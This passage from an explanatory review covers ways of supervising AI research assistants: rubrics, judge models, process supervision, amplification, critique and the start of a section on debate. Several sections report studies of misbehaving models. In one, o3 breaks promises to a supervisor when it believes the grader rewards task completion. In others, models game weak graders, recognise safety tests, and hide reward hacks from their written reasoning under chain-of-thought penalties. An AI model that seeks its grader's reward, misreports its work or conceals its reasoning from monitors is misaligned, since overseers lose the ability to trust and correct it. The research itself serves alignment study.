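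The grader's weaknesses showed up during training. Its scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped keeping up. The plans had started to include superfluous details, which seem to have raised the weaker grader's scores. It also rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient while Claude rated them as less so, and the experts' judgments of feasibility suggest Claude was right. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. They could do this because a stronger grader existed. They acknowledge that a company training the world's most capable model would need people for this check.

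### Learning what scientists will cite

A person or a model has to write down what makes research good before a rubric can be used. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead, reasoning that scientists cite work they find valuable. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. They then trained a model called Scientific Judge by rewarding it for picking the more cited paper based on the two titles and abstracts.

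An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 70% to 83%, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 82%. The model did equally well on papers from 2025, after the period it was trained on. It also became better at predicting which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores. Its advantage remained in pairs matched by author and institution, so it had learned to do more than recognise famous names.

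Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-ups to published papers. The Thinker writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Google's co-scientist ranks hypotheses in a similar way but doesn't train on the results.

A panel of three other language models preferred the trained Thinker's ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the figure was 73%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on a language model's preferences, and the rest came from the citation data.

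The judge learned from published papers, whose abstracts usually describe completed work, which limits what they can promise. It later graded abstracts that the Thinker wrote for work nobody had done, so the Thinker could raise its reward by promising more. Tong and colleagues note that they did not test any of the ideas in experiments and that citations miss some important papers for years. They also don't claim to have removed every bias from citations. Research on a fashionable topic may attract citations whether or not it is good.

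### How reliable are rubrics and judge models?

Rubrics written by people avoid some of these problems but are slow to produce. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took more than 2,800 hours of human work to write 101 questions and their grading criteria for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made final changes. This produced 2,593 criteria, about 26 per question. Each has a weight from −5 to 5, so a report can lose points for errors and irrelevant material. The best agents met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mostly because they missed things the question only implied or reasoned badly about what they had found.

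A judge model still has to apply the criteria, and judges disagree. *Autorubric* (2026) had two judge models mark the same reports on AI research questions, and they agreed on 78.5% of the criteria. They disagreed on about 14% to 15% of criteria requiring lists or depth, but on 28% of those requiring critical analysis. The difference between Google's research agent and OpenAI's was statistically significant under only one judge's marks.

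Simpler marks seem to be more reliable. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared three judges' verdicts with 3,695 verdicts that people had reviewed. Both the judges and the people chose among three verdicts for each criterion. All three judges agreed more closely with people when the researchers later counted every verdict except "satisfied" as a no.

Agreement was much weaker on Goel and colleagues' research plans, where the majority vote of three leading models agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the models and the experts each picked either plan half the time, they would agree on about 65% of the pairs. A judge like this can detect an average difference over hundreds of plans, but it is unreliable for choosing the better of two particular plans. Experts also disagree with each other about research plans, so the models' errors explain only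 part of the difference.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) avoids the question of taste by planting errors. Its researchers took the reports and working logs of deep research agents and had a language model insert one specific flaw into each, such as a claim that the source doesn't support, while leaving everything else alone. Two people checked that the flaw was there and that the original didn't have it. Each judge then scored the two versions separately, and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score. These were the success rates of some of the best of the 14 judges:

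| Judge | Flaws in reasoning | Flaws in tool use | Flaws in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26% | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 27% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19% | 53% | 35% |

Equal scores counted as failures, so these numbers don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. A judge that gave every version the same score would get 0%, and several small models came close to that. But equal scores are a problem for training, because if a report scores the same with or without an unsupported claim, training won't discourage such claims. Newer judges may well do better. *Time to REFLECT* also found that judges were more reliable when they assessed one step or passage at a time than when they gave a single overall score.

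### Learning to please the grader

An unreliable grader gives some wrong rewards. A more worrying possibility is that the model learns to work out what its grader rewards and does that, even when it knows that its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to help behaves identically to one that aims for a high reward whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

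To separate them, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Telling the model this in a prompt wouldn't have worked as well, since it might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised a test.

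Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a task that they could complete only by using it. Højmark and colleagues ran the test on two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
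|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was very honest when it believed that honesty would earn a reward, even though it believed that OpenAI's leadership cared more about finishing the task. When it believed that finishing the task would earn a reward and that leadership cared more about honesty, it usually lied. The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

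A larger set of tests makes it less likely that the result came simply from the late version being better at absorbing the documents. The researchers based these tests on harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader when the grader conflicted with somebody else. Its behaviour changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

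Models that have learned to cheat seem especially prone to this. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. When they switched the grader's supposed preference on one question of style, the original model's behaviour changed by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15.

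These experiments used coding tasks and versions of o3 that OpenAI never released, and nobody has run the same test on a model trained to write research plans. But a research assistant trained on rubrics would be in a similar position. Goel and colleagues' model began adding details that raised its scores from its own grader but not from the stronger one. It may have done so without reasoning about a grader at all, in which case training with a better grader would correct the habit. A model that had learned to work out what its grader rewards would also adapt to the better grader, but it would return to superfluous detail, or something worse, wherever it expected a weaker one.

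Højmark and colleagues warn that training on more varied examples, the usual remedy, may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader gets the same reward as one that does the right thing for its own sake. Such a model could also do well in safety tests, which also have graders. Some of the models they examined recognised that a test was about reward-seeking and chose the users' preference because they expected that answer to score better.

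## Process supervision, which grades the steps

Process supervision grades the steps that led to a plan or report, whereas a rubric usually grades the finished product. In 2022 Ought, a research lab then building an AI research assistant called Elicit, argued that process supervision was the way to get useful work from AI on questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Ought's argument

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, distinguishes AI systems by what their developers reward. An outcome-based system learns from how well its final results turn out. A process-based system learns from feedback on each part of a task, which people have divided into parts they understand.

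Learning from outcomes is easiest when they arrive quickly. A company can find out within minutes whether a video kept somebody watching, but it takes 30 years to score a forecast of a vaccine's effects over 30 years. Ought puts policy decisions and AI alignment research in the same group as the vaccine forecast. It worried that AI would become very good at persuading people and holding their attention, but much less good at helping them plan.

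People often trust work before they see the outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Ought wanted to treat literature reviews, Elicit's main job, the same way. In its example, a person is deciding whether to take iron supplements. The assistant would clarify the question, search for papers, and check whether each one studied similar people, whether it was a randomised trial, and how likely it was to be biased. It would discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. The user may never find out whether the advice was right, but they can see whether it relied on a bad study.

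The essay also argues for process supervision on safety grounds. If developers reward good-looking results, a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. Feedback on the steps doesn't depend on that measurement.

Ought concedes that training a whole system on a single score will almost always raise that score more than grading its steps will. In image recognition and language processing, systems made of separate, understandable parts performed much worse than systems trained on a single score. One reply to Ought's essay was that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it defining the outcome more carefully. That is good advice for a problem like weak-to-strong supervision, where Anthropic's agents had a score to raise, but it doesn't help with the vaccine forecast.

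### A right answer from two wrong steps

Mathematics is the easiest place to see the difference between the two kinds of supervision. Suppose the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A model writes:

1. Call the numerator *x*. The denominator is 3*x* − 7.
2. Then *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, so 5*x* = 6*x* − 14.
3. Subtract 6*x* from both sides to get *x* = −14.
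4. Multiply both sides by −1 to get *x* = 14.

The answer is correct, but step 3 should say −*x* = −14, and step 4 changes the sign on only one side. The two errors cancel. A program that compares the answer with the key gives it full marks, and training on that grade makes both errors more likely.

A process reward model is a language model trained to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is correct. A developer collects solutions with a label on every step and trains the model to predict the labels. The model can then score a new solution, for example by multiplying its probabilities for the steps. If it assigns probabilities of 99%, 98%, 5% and 20% to the steps shown above, the solution scores about 0.01. A correct solution with four steps at 98% each scores about 0.92.

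Developers can use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, or have a model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score. The scores also make it clearer what to fix, because they show which step went wrong first. Marking a whole solution wrong gives little information on a hard problem, where nearly every attempt contains a mistake.

### Early results

The first comparisons of process and outcome supervision used school mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that Uesato and colleagues (2022) found similar rates of wrong final answers with both methods on grade-school problems, and that process supervision needed less data to achieve those results.

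Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and in most solutions they stopped at the first mistake. The researchers then trained a process reward model based on GPT-4. Another model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution the reward model picked had the right answer 78.2% of the time.

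They also tried the method on 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, choosing among 100 solutions to each:

| How the solution was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 61.3% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions, which the large process reward model labeled in place of people. Process supervision did better than outcome supervision at every training set size. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's team saw no such advantage because it had collected too little feedback on steps. This is plausible, since a little process supervision also did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision in the new data.

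### Who labels the steps when nobody knows the answer?

Although these experiments graded steps, they relied on known answers throughout. Lightman and colleagues used the answers to filter the examples that taught the solution-writing model its format, and to find convincing solutions with wrong answers, which were the most useful ones to label. In the experiments with smaller models, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as valuable. The people labelling the steps saw the final answers, because these sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. The researchers also needed the answers to measure whether their methods worked.

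Labelling steps by hand is slow, so later researchers automated it. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. If 12 out of 16 do, the step scores 0.75. This method requires an answer key, and it can reward a bad step. For example, some continuations from the mistaken step "*x* = −14" will drop the minus sign because a negative numerator is unusual, and they will raise the step's score by reaching the correct answer.

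When a problem has no known answer, the labels have to come from people who can follow the argument, or from a model that has learned to grade as they do. Using a model is cheaper, and a Chinese company has tried it on proofs.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading the grader

Competition proofs have no final number to compare, and a flawed argument can end with the right conclusion because the problem states it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language without giving it reference solutions. The system gives each proof one overall score, but bases it on a written analysis of the key steps. The training went roughly like this:

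1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. They trained a grader to list a proof's faults and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians'. If they gave a proof 0.5 and the grader gave it 1, the grader earned 0.5.
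3. This left a loophole, since the grader could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Mathematicians therefore rated some of the grader's reports, and the researchers used the ratings to train a checker. It judges whether the faults in a report are real and whether they justify the score.
4. They continued training the grader with its reward multiplied by the checker's mark, so that inventing faults no longer paid.
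5. They trained a proof writer, using the grader's scores as rewards.

On problems set aside for testing, the checker's average mark for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the rise could reflect the grader learning what earns high marks from the checker rather than writing better reports.

The proof writer also had to assess its own proof. Earlier versions had tended to call their proofs correct even when the grader easily found mistakes. The new reward was

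0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (mark for the self-assessment)

The self-assessment earned more the closer its score was to the grader's, and the checker's mark multiplied this part too. If the checker gives full marks, the rewards are:

| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

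A writer therefore earns the most by fixing its proof or, if it can't, by admitting the flaw. But the formula rewards agreement with the grader, so it rewards honesty only when the grader is right. If the grader misses a flaw and gives a proof 1, a writer that reports the flaw and scores itself 0.5 gets at most 0.88, while one that scores itself 1 could get 1.

### Labels without mathematicians

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues had the grader read each new proof many times. The checker assessed each reported fault several times, and the majority verdict decided whether it was real. A proof got a low score if enough reported faults were confirmed, and a 1 if none were. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the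 mathematicians entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

Repeated reading works well against mistakes the grader sometimes notices. If it has a 20% chance of catching a particular flaw each time, the chance of missing it in 64 independent readings is 0.8⁶⁴, or less than one in a million. But if the grader can't recognize that a certain argument is invalid, it will miss the flaw all 64 times. Majority voting on answers has the same weakness.

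For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The mathematicians who marked its best attempts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proof.

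This is good evidence that a model can learn to grade arguments without a reference solution. Competition problems are easier to grade than research, though, because somebody has already solved them, the proofs are fairly short, and they use a limited stock of techniques. The grading instructions also require a proof of every result cited. That rule would have exposed some of the errors in First Proof, where systems cited a result instead of proving the hardest step. Few research papers could follow it, because most build on long proofs by other people.

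A trained grader also gives weaker assurance than Lean, which rejects any invalid step. But the grader can assess ordinary writing, so process supervision could in principle extend to arguments that nobody can formalise.

### From proofs to research agents

By 2026 process supervision had spread to agents that use tools and work for days. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a review of safeguards for such agents. Some research systems that year already had checks on intermediate steps, such as the code check before each training run in Anthropic's August study. *Time to REFLECT* found that judge models also seem better suited to grading single steps than whole reports.

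A correct step is much harder to define in research than in algebra. Dropping a hypothesis after a weak result may be sensible or premature, and it is often unclear which until later.

Even in mathematics, a step can look sound and be wrong. In First Proof, ChatGPT's proof about the heat equation had a flaw that only an expert was likely to spot. Long projects also give a grader more chances to miss a bad step. A grader that catches 95% of bad steps has a 40% chance of missing at least one in a project that contains ten.

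Steps can also be good individually and still make little progress. Lightman and colleagues first had people choose among alternative next steps, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks. Their final instructions reserved the best label for steps that move towards the solution. People who can see the answer can judge that fairly well, but in open-ended research nobody knows the solution, so a grader can easily mistake activity for progress. The TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluations did plenty of competent work that didn't save its paper.

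For ambitious research, the most important limit of process supervision may be that people approve only of steps they understand. MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level from the results of its games, with no human examples. Its designers didn't need to understand why a move was good. If they had rewarded only moves that experts approved of in advance, the program would probably have played like those experts. A research assistant trained on approved steps could likewise learn to avoid strange methods that work.

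Ought would presumably accept some of this loss in exchange for work that people can follow. But in Lightman and colleagues' mathematics tests, process supervision led to more right answers. They say it is unknown how far this result applies to other subjects.

### When training changes only what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to provide steps to grade. In October 2026 Google reported the results of accidentally grading this reasoning in a small training run, which was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had also applied to the model's written reasoning.

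Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

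If the model hacked 100 times at the start, and hacking rose by the same 26% as the signs of it, the model would have left 11 hacks unmentioned at the start and about 46 out of 126 at the end. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

This was one small run, and the signs of hacking are only a proxy for hacking. But in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

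*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* separates the reward for a model's output from the reward for the text of its reasoning. If a shortcut still earns the output a high score, and the penalty depends on the text, the model gets the most reward by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the text.

OpenAI also accidentally let its graders see the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still tries to avoid grading reasoning because it expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage.

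The amount of training seems to matter. *CoT Monitoring* describes OpenAI experiments from 2025 in which light training with a penalty based on the reasoning made agents more capable and better behaved. With enough training, the models learned to hide their intentions, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep written reasoning honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open-source models learned to cheat on their tasks. When training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, one of them learned to cheat while its reasoning described solving the problem properly.

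None of this is a problem for grading proofs, because the steps are the work itself, and their validity doesn't depend on what the model was thinking when it wrote them. An agent's reasoning is more like a record of the work, and it can leave things out. In InnovationEval, Fable 5's reasoning revealed why it was repeating training runs. Penalising such admissions might have taught it to stop writing them, while a grader that counted the training runs in the computer's logs would have given it a reason to stop repeating them.

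## Amplification, which splits a question into parts

Process supervision only works if somebody can tell whether each step is good. Amplification helps that person by splitting a hard question into parts for AI assistants to answer. The person only has to choose the parts and combine the answers.

### The loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed doing this repeatedly to train a model on questions that nobody could answer or mark alone. They called the method iterated amplification:

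1. A person gets a question and puts subquestions to several copies of the current model.
2. The person uses the replies to answer the original question.
3. Training teaches the model to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.
4. The improved model becomes the new assistant, and the person can now answer harder questions.

At first the model replies at random, so the person can answer only the easiest questions. Once the model has learned those answers, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. To save time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies, and produces most of the training examples.

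The method's only standard is the person's judgement about what to ask and how to weigh the replies, and it uses no reference answers or score. If it works, the final model gives roughly the answers that a very large team of copies of that person would reach.

### Shuffling cards

The original experiments used five small computing tasks. One was like predicting where a card in a 64-card deck will be after the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times. The question of where a card is after 20 shuffles splits into where it is after 10 and where a card in that position goes after 10 more. Because the answers for larger numbers of shuffles build on those for smaller numbers, the model learned the smaller numbers first. Another task was to find the shortest route between two points in a network.

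The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The small number of demonstrations matters because people would have to supply them in a real application.

No person took part in the experiments. A short program split the questions, since the researchers already knew a perfect way to do it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn messier ways of splitting them.

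### Does a trial support its conclusion?

Suppose a trial gives 100 people a drug for fatigue and another 100 a placebo. The paper reports that 75% of people on the drug improved, compared with 60% on the placebo, and concludes that the drug works. A doctor might ask AI assistants:

- Did chance decide who got the drug?
- Could participants tell which pill they were taking?
- How many people in each group finished the trial?
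- Which people did the paper count in its percentages?
- Did the researchers choose this measure of fatigue before they saw the results?

The assistants reply that 80 people finished in the drug group and 95 in the placebo group, and that the paper counted only those people. So 60 people improved on the drug and 57 on the placebo. If nobody who dropped out got better, the improvement rates for the full groups were 60% and 57%. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the doctor can reject the paper's conclusion without reading the paper.

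Training then teaches the model to reach this verdict in one step. Later, the doctor can ask whether the drug works and use "Does this trial support its conclusion?" as a subquestion for each of 30 trials.

The method could also fail on the same trial. One assistant reads that the two pills looked identical and replies that participants couldn't tell them apart. Another, asked about side effects, replies that the drug gave most people a dry mouth. Both replies are accurate, but together they suggest that many people guessed they were on the drug, which could explain why they felt better. The doctor will notice this only if they ask about side effects and connect the two replies.

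### Ten parts at 95%

If an answer depends on ten independent parts, and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each part depends on ten more, the chance that all hundred are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For all ten parts to be right 95% of the time, each must be right about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that one wrong part ruins the answer, which often isn't true. If 28 out of 30 trials found a benefit, misreading two of them wouldn't change the conclusion. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows how a weak checker can take advantage of this. Suppose a conclusion can be wrong only if more than a tenth of the replies behind it are wrong. Then someone who checks 30 replies at random has at least a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding an error if the conclusion is wrong, even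 if there are millions of replies. The paper's checker also returns the AI model to a saved state between questions, so the model can't adjust one reply to fit another. In a test on computations that called a digit-recognition program up to 67 million times, the checker typically had to repeat about 76 of the calls.

The fatigue trial didn't have this safety margin, because the verdict depended on the replies about who dropped out. A checker who sampled a few replies at random could easily have missed an error in one of those.

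### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried splitting on real text. A program cut each book into short passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised them. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They compared each summary only with the text it was based on, which was often a set of earlier summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting each example from someone who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

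For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Some human summaries got the same ratings, but on average the model's were much worse and often read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any single part, as one would expect if errors accumulate. A model trained only on the opening passages and one summary of them did about as well as one also trained on the later and higher-level parts of the books. This saves effort, since feedback on a small part of the task was enough, but it also means the researchers found no way to teach the model to combine the parts better.

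Some errors came from the splitting itself. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point out that a detail in a mystery may matter only because of what happens 200 pages later, and that many small signs of resentment may each be too minor to include in a chapter summary.

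### Ought's questions about papers

Ought, the lab that argued for process supervision, tested splitting on scientific papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, started with the method that its research assistant Elicit already used, which picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from that. A person compared the answers with correct ones, found the step that had failed, improved it or split it further, and repeated the process. These are the results on papers set aside for testing:

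| Question | Before | After | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Various questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The detailed results support splitting less than the totals do. To find out whether a trial had a placebo, the researchers first split the question into the steps they would follow themselves, which were to list the groups in the trial and then check whether any of them received a placebo. These steps contributed almost nothing to the improvement, nearly all of which came from asking the same question about every paragraph and combining the answers. A simple rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, although it could describe the placebo only 10% of the time.

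Most of the original errors occurred because the system picked the wrong paragraph. Models at the time made poor use of long texts, and putting as much of the paper as possible into the prompt didn't help much. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so they may gain much less from this kind of splitting. Reppert and colleagues also knew what to fix because they had the correct answers throughout, whereas somebody splitting an open question would not know which step had failed.

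### Helping a person to grade

Assistants can also help a person grade an answer rather than write one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this recursive reward modelling. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and a developer can use its predictions as rewards to train an agent. People first train an agent this way on a simple task. That agent then helps them rate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them rate a third, and so on. A person rating a research plan might have one agent check the statistics and another check the citations.

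OpenAI tried the first stage of this on computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

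CriticGPT found far more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years of Python experience and took about 50 minutes per program. On errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did. Reviewers who edited its critiques found about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

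The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had called flawless. When it flagged a problem in an answer, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a serious problem. Without a critique, second reviewers found a serious problem in only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a false critique. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether models trained with CriticGPT's help write better code.

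Critiques need checking too, and one idea is to critique them in turn. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates answer exam questions, compare pairs of answers, and compare pairs of those comparisons. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%. But the 91% figure draws on five pieces of work, and a majority vote among five ordinary answers scored 82%, so most of the improvement came from having more people look at the question.

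They then gave people material written by an AI model, on harder mathematics. People got 44% right alone, 69% after comparing two of the model's answers, and 70% after comparing two of its critiques. At the next level, their accuracy fell to 66%. People still did slightly better than the model, which scored about 64% at best, but the extra layers of criticism added almost nothing.

### When help misleads the judge

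Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, is a particular danger for someone judging an AI system that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, with two possible answers to each. The freelancers knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes.

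Half of the participants also received a list of subquestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. So roughly 1,700 hours of research made people no more accurate than accepting GPT-4's answers unchecked, but more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong.

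This result is discouraging for amplification because the subquestions were reasonable. Experts reviewed the cases GPT-4 got wrong and thought each list had at least one subquestion that was likely to point to the mistake. The freelancers had these subquestions but still missed many of the errors.

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suspect that people simply answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. This strategy will help less as models come to know nearly everything their judges know.

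Other experiments suggest that the form of the help matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, had people check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, but on the 280 sentences it was least sure about, it was right 61% of the time and people were right 71% of the time. Letting people decide these cases raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the web pages and quotations that the AI fact-checker had found raised it to 91.3%.

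Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. In a later round, when people had improved with practice, the quotations no longer made a difference, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people deciding which law a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, people were right 28 percentage points more often with "evaluative" help than with conventional explanations. Evaluative help usually means evidence for and against each option. Experts miss AI errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted.

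AI help may also make judges agree too much. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is a small sample, but if sharing a critique makes reviewers agree, an editor loses the disagreement that would have been a useful warning that the paper is hard to judge.

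### Can research insight be split?

Amplification assumes that people can split research into parts that each need little context. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is less demanding than it sounds. The splitting can be very wasteful, because ten copies of a model only have to do slightly better than one for the next model to learn something. The copies can work one after another, so the method isn't limited to tasks that people could do in parallel. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though careers and rivalries get in the way, and the copies have neither. The trained model also doesn't have to work in parts. It can learn to handle the problem as a whole, as long as the work on the parts was good enough to teach it the right answers.

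The best argument against this is that having an insight often means noticing that two facts belong together, and nobody can ask for the connection before suspecting it exists. In the bacterial puzzle that Google's co-scientist solved, an assistant could easily have looked up any one of the published pieces, but the hard part was putting them together. Choosing the subquestions can itself be a subquestion, as Christiano and colleagues suggest, but whoever answers it needs to know about all the pieces.

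Larger parts would preserve more context. An assistant that reads all of *Pride and Prejudice* won't mistake a dance for a marriage. But a person would then have to trust a judgement about a whole book, which splitting the task was meant to avoid. The disagreement is partly about whether parts can be small enough to check and still large enough to make sense.

Splitting looks more promising for checking research than for doing it. Lean can check a proof step by step even if finding the proof took an idea that couldn't be split into parts. Research papers are harder to check this way because two parts can each look correct but contradict each other. For example, the TabPFN paper describes one test in two conflicting ways. Assistants that each read one section would have found nothing wrong. One of them would have had to compare every description of the test, which is easy once somebody has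 thought of it.

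## Debate, where two AI systems argue before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One system makes an argument, and a second tries to win by pointing out the weakest part of it. This gives the second system the job of working out which subquestions to ask, which amplification leaves to the person judging.

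### The rules

A debate goes like this:

1. Two AI systems, often copies of one model, get the same question, and each gives an answer.
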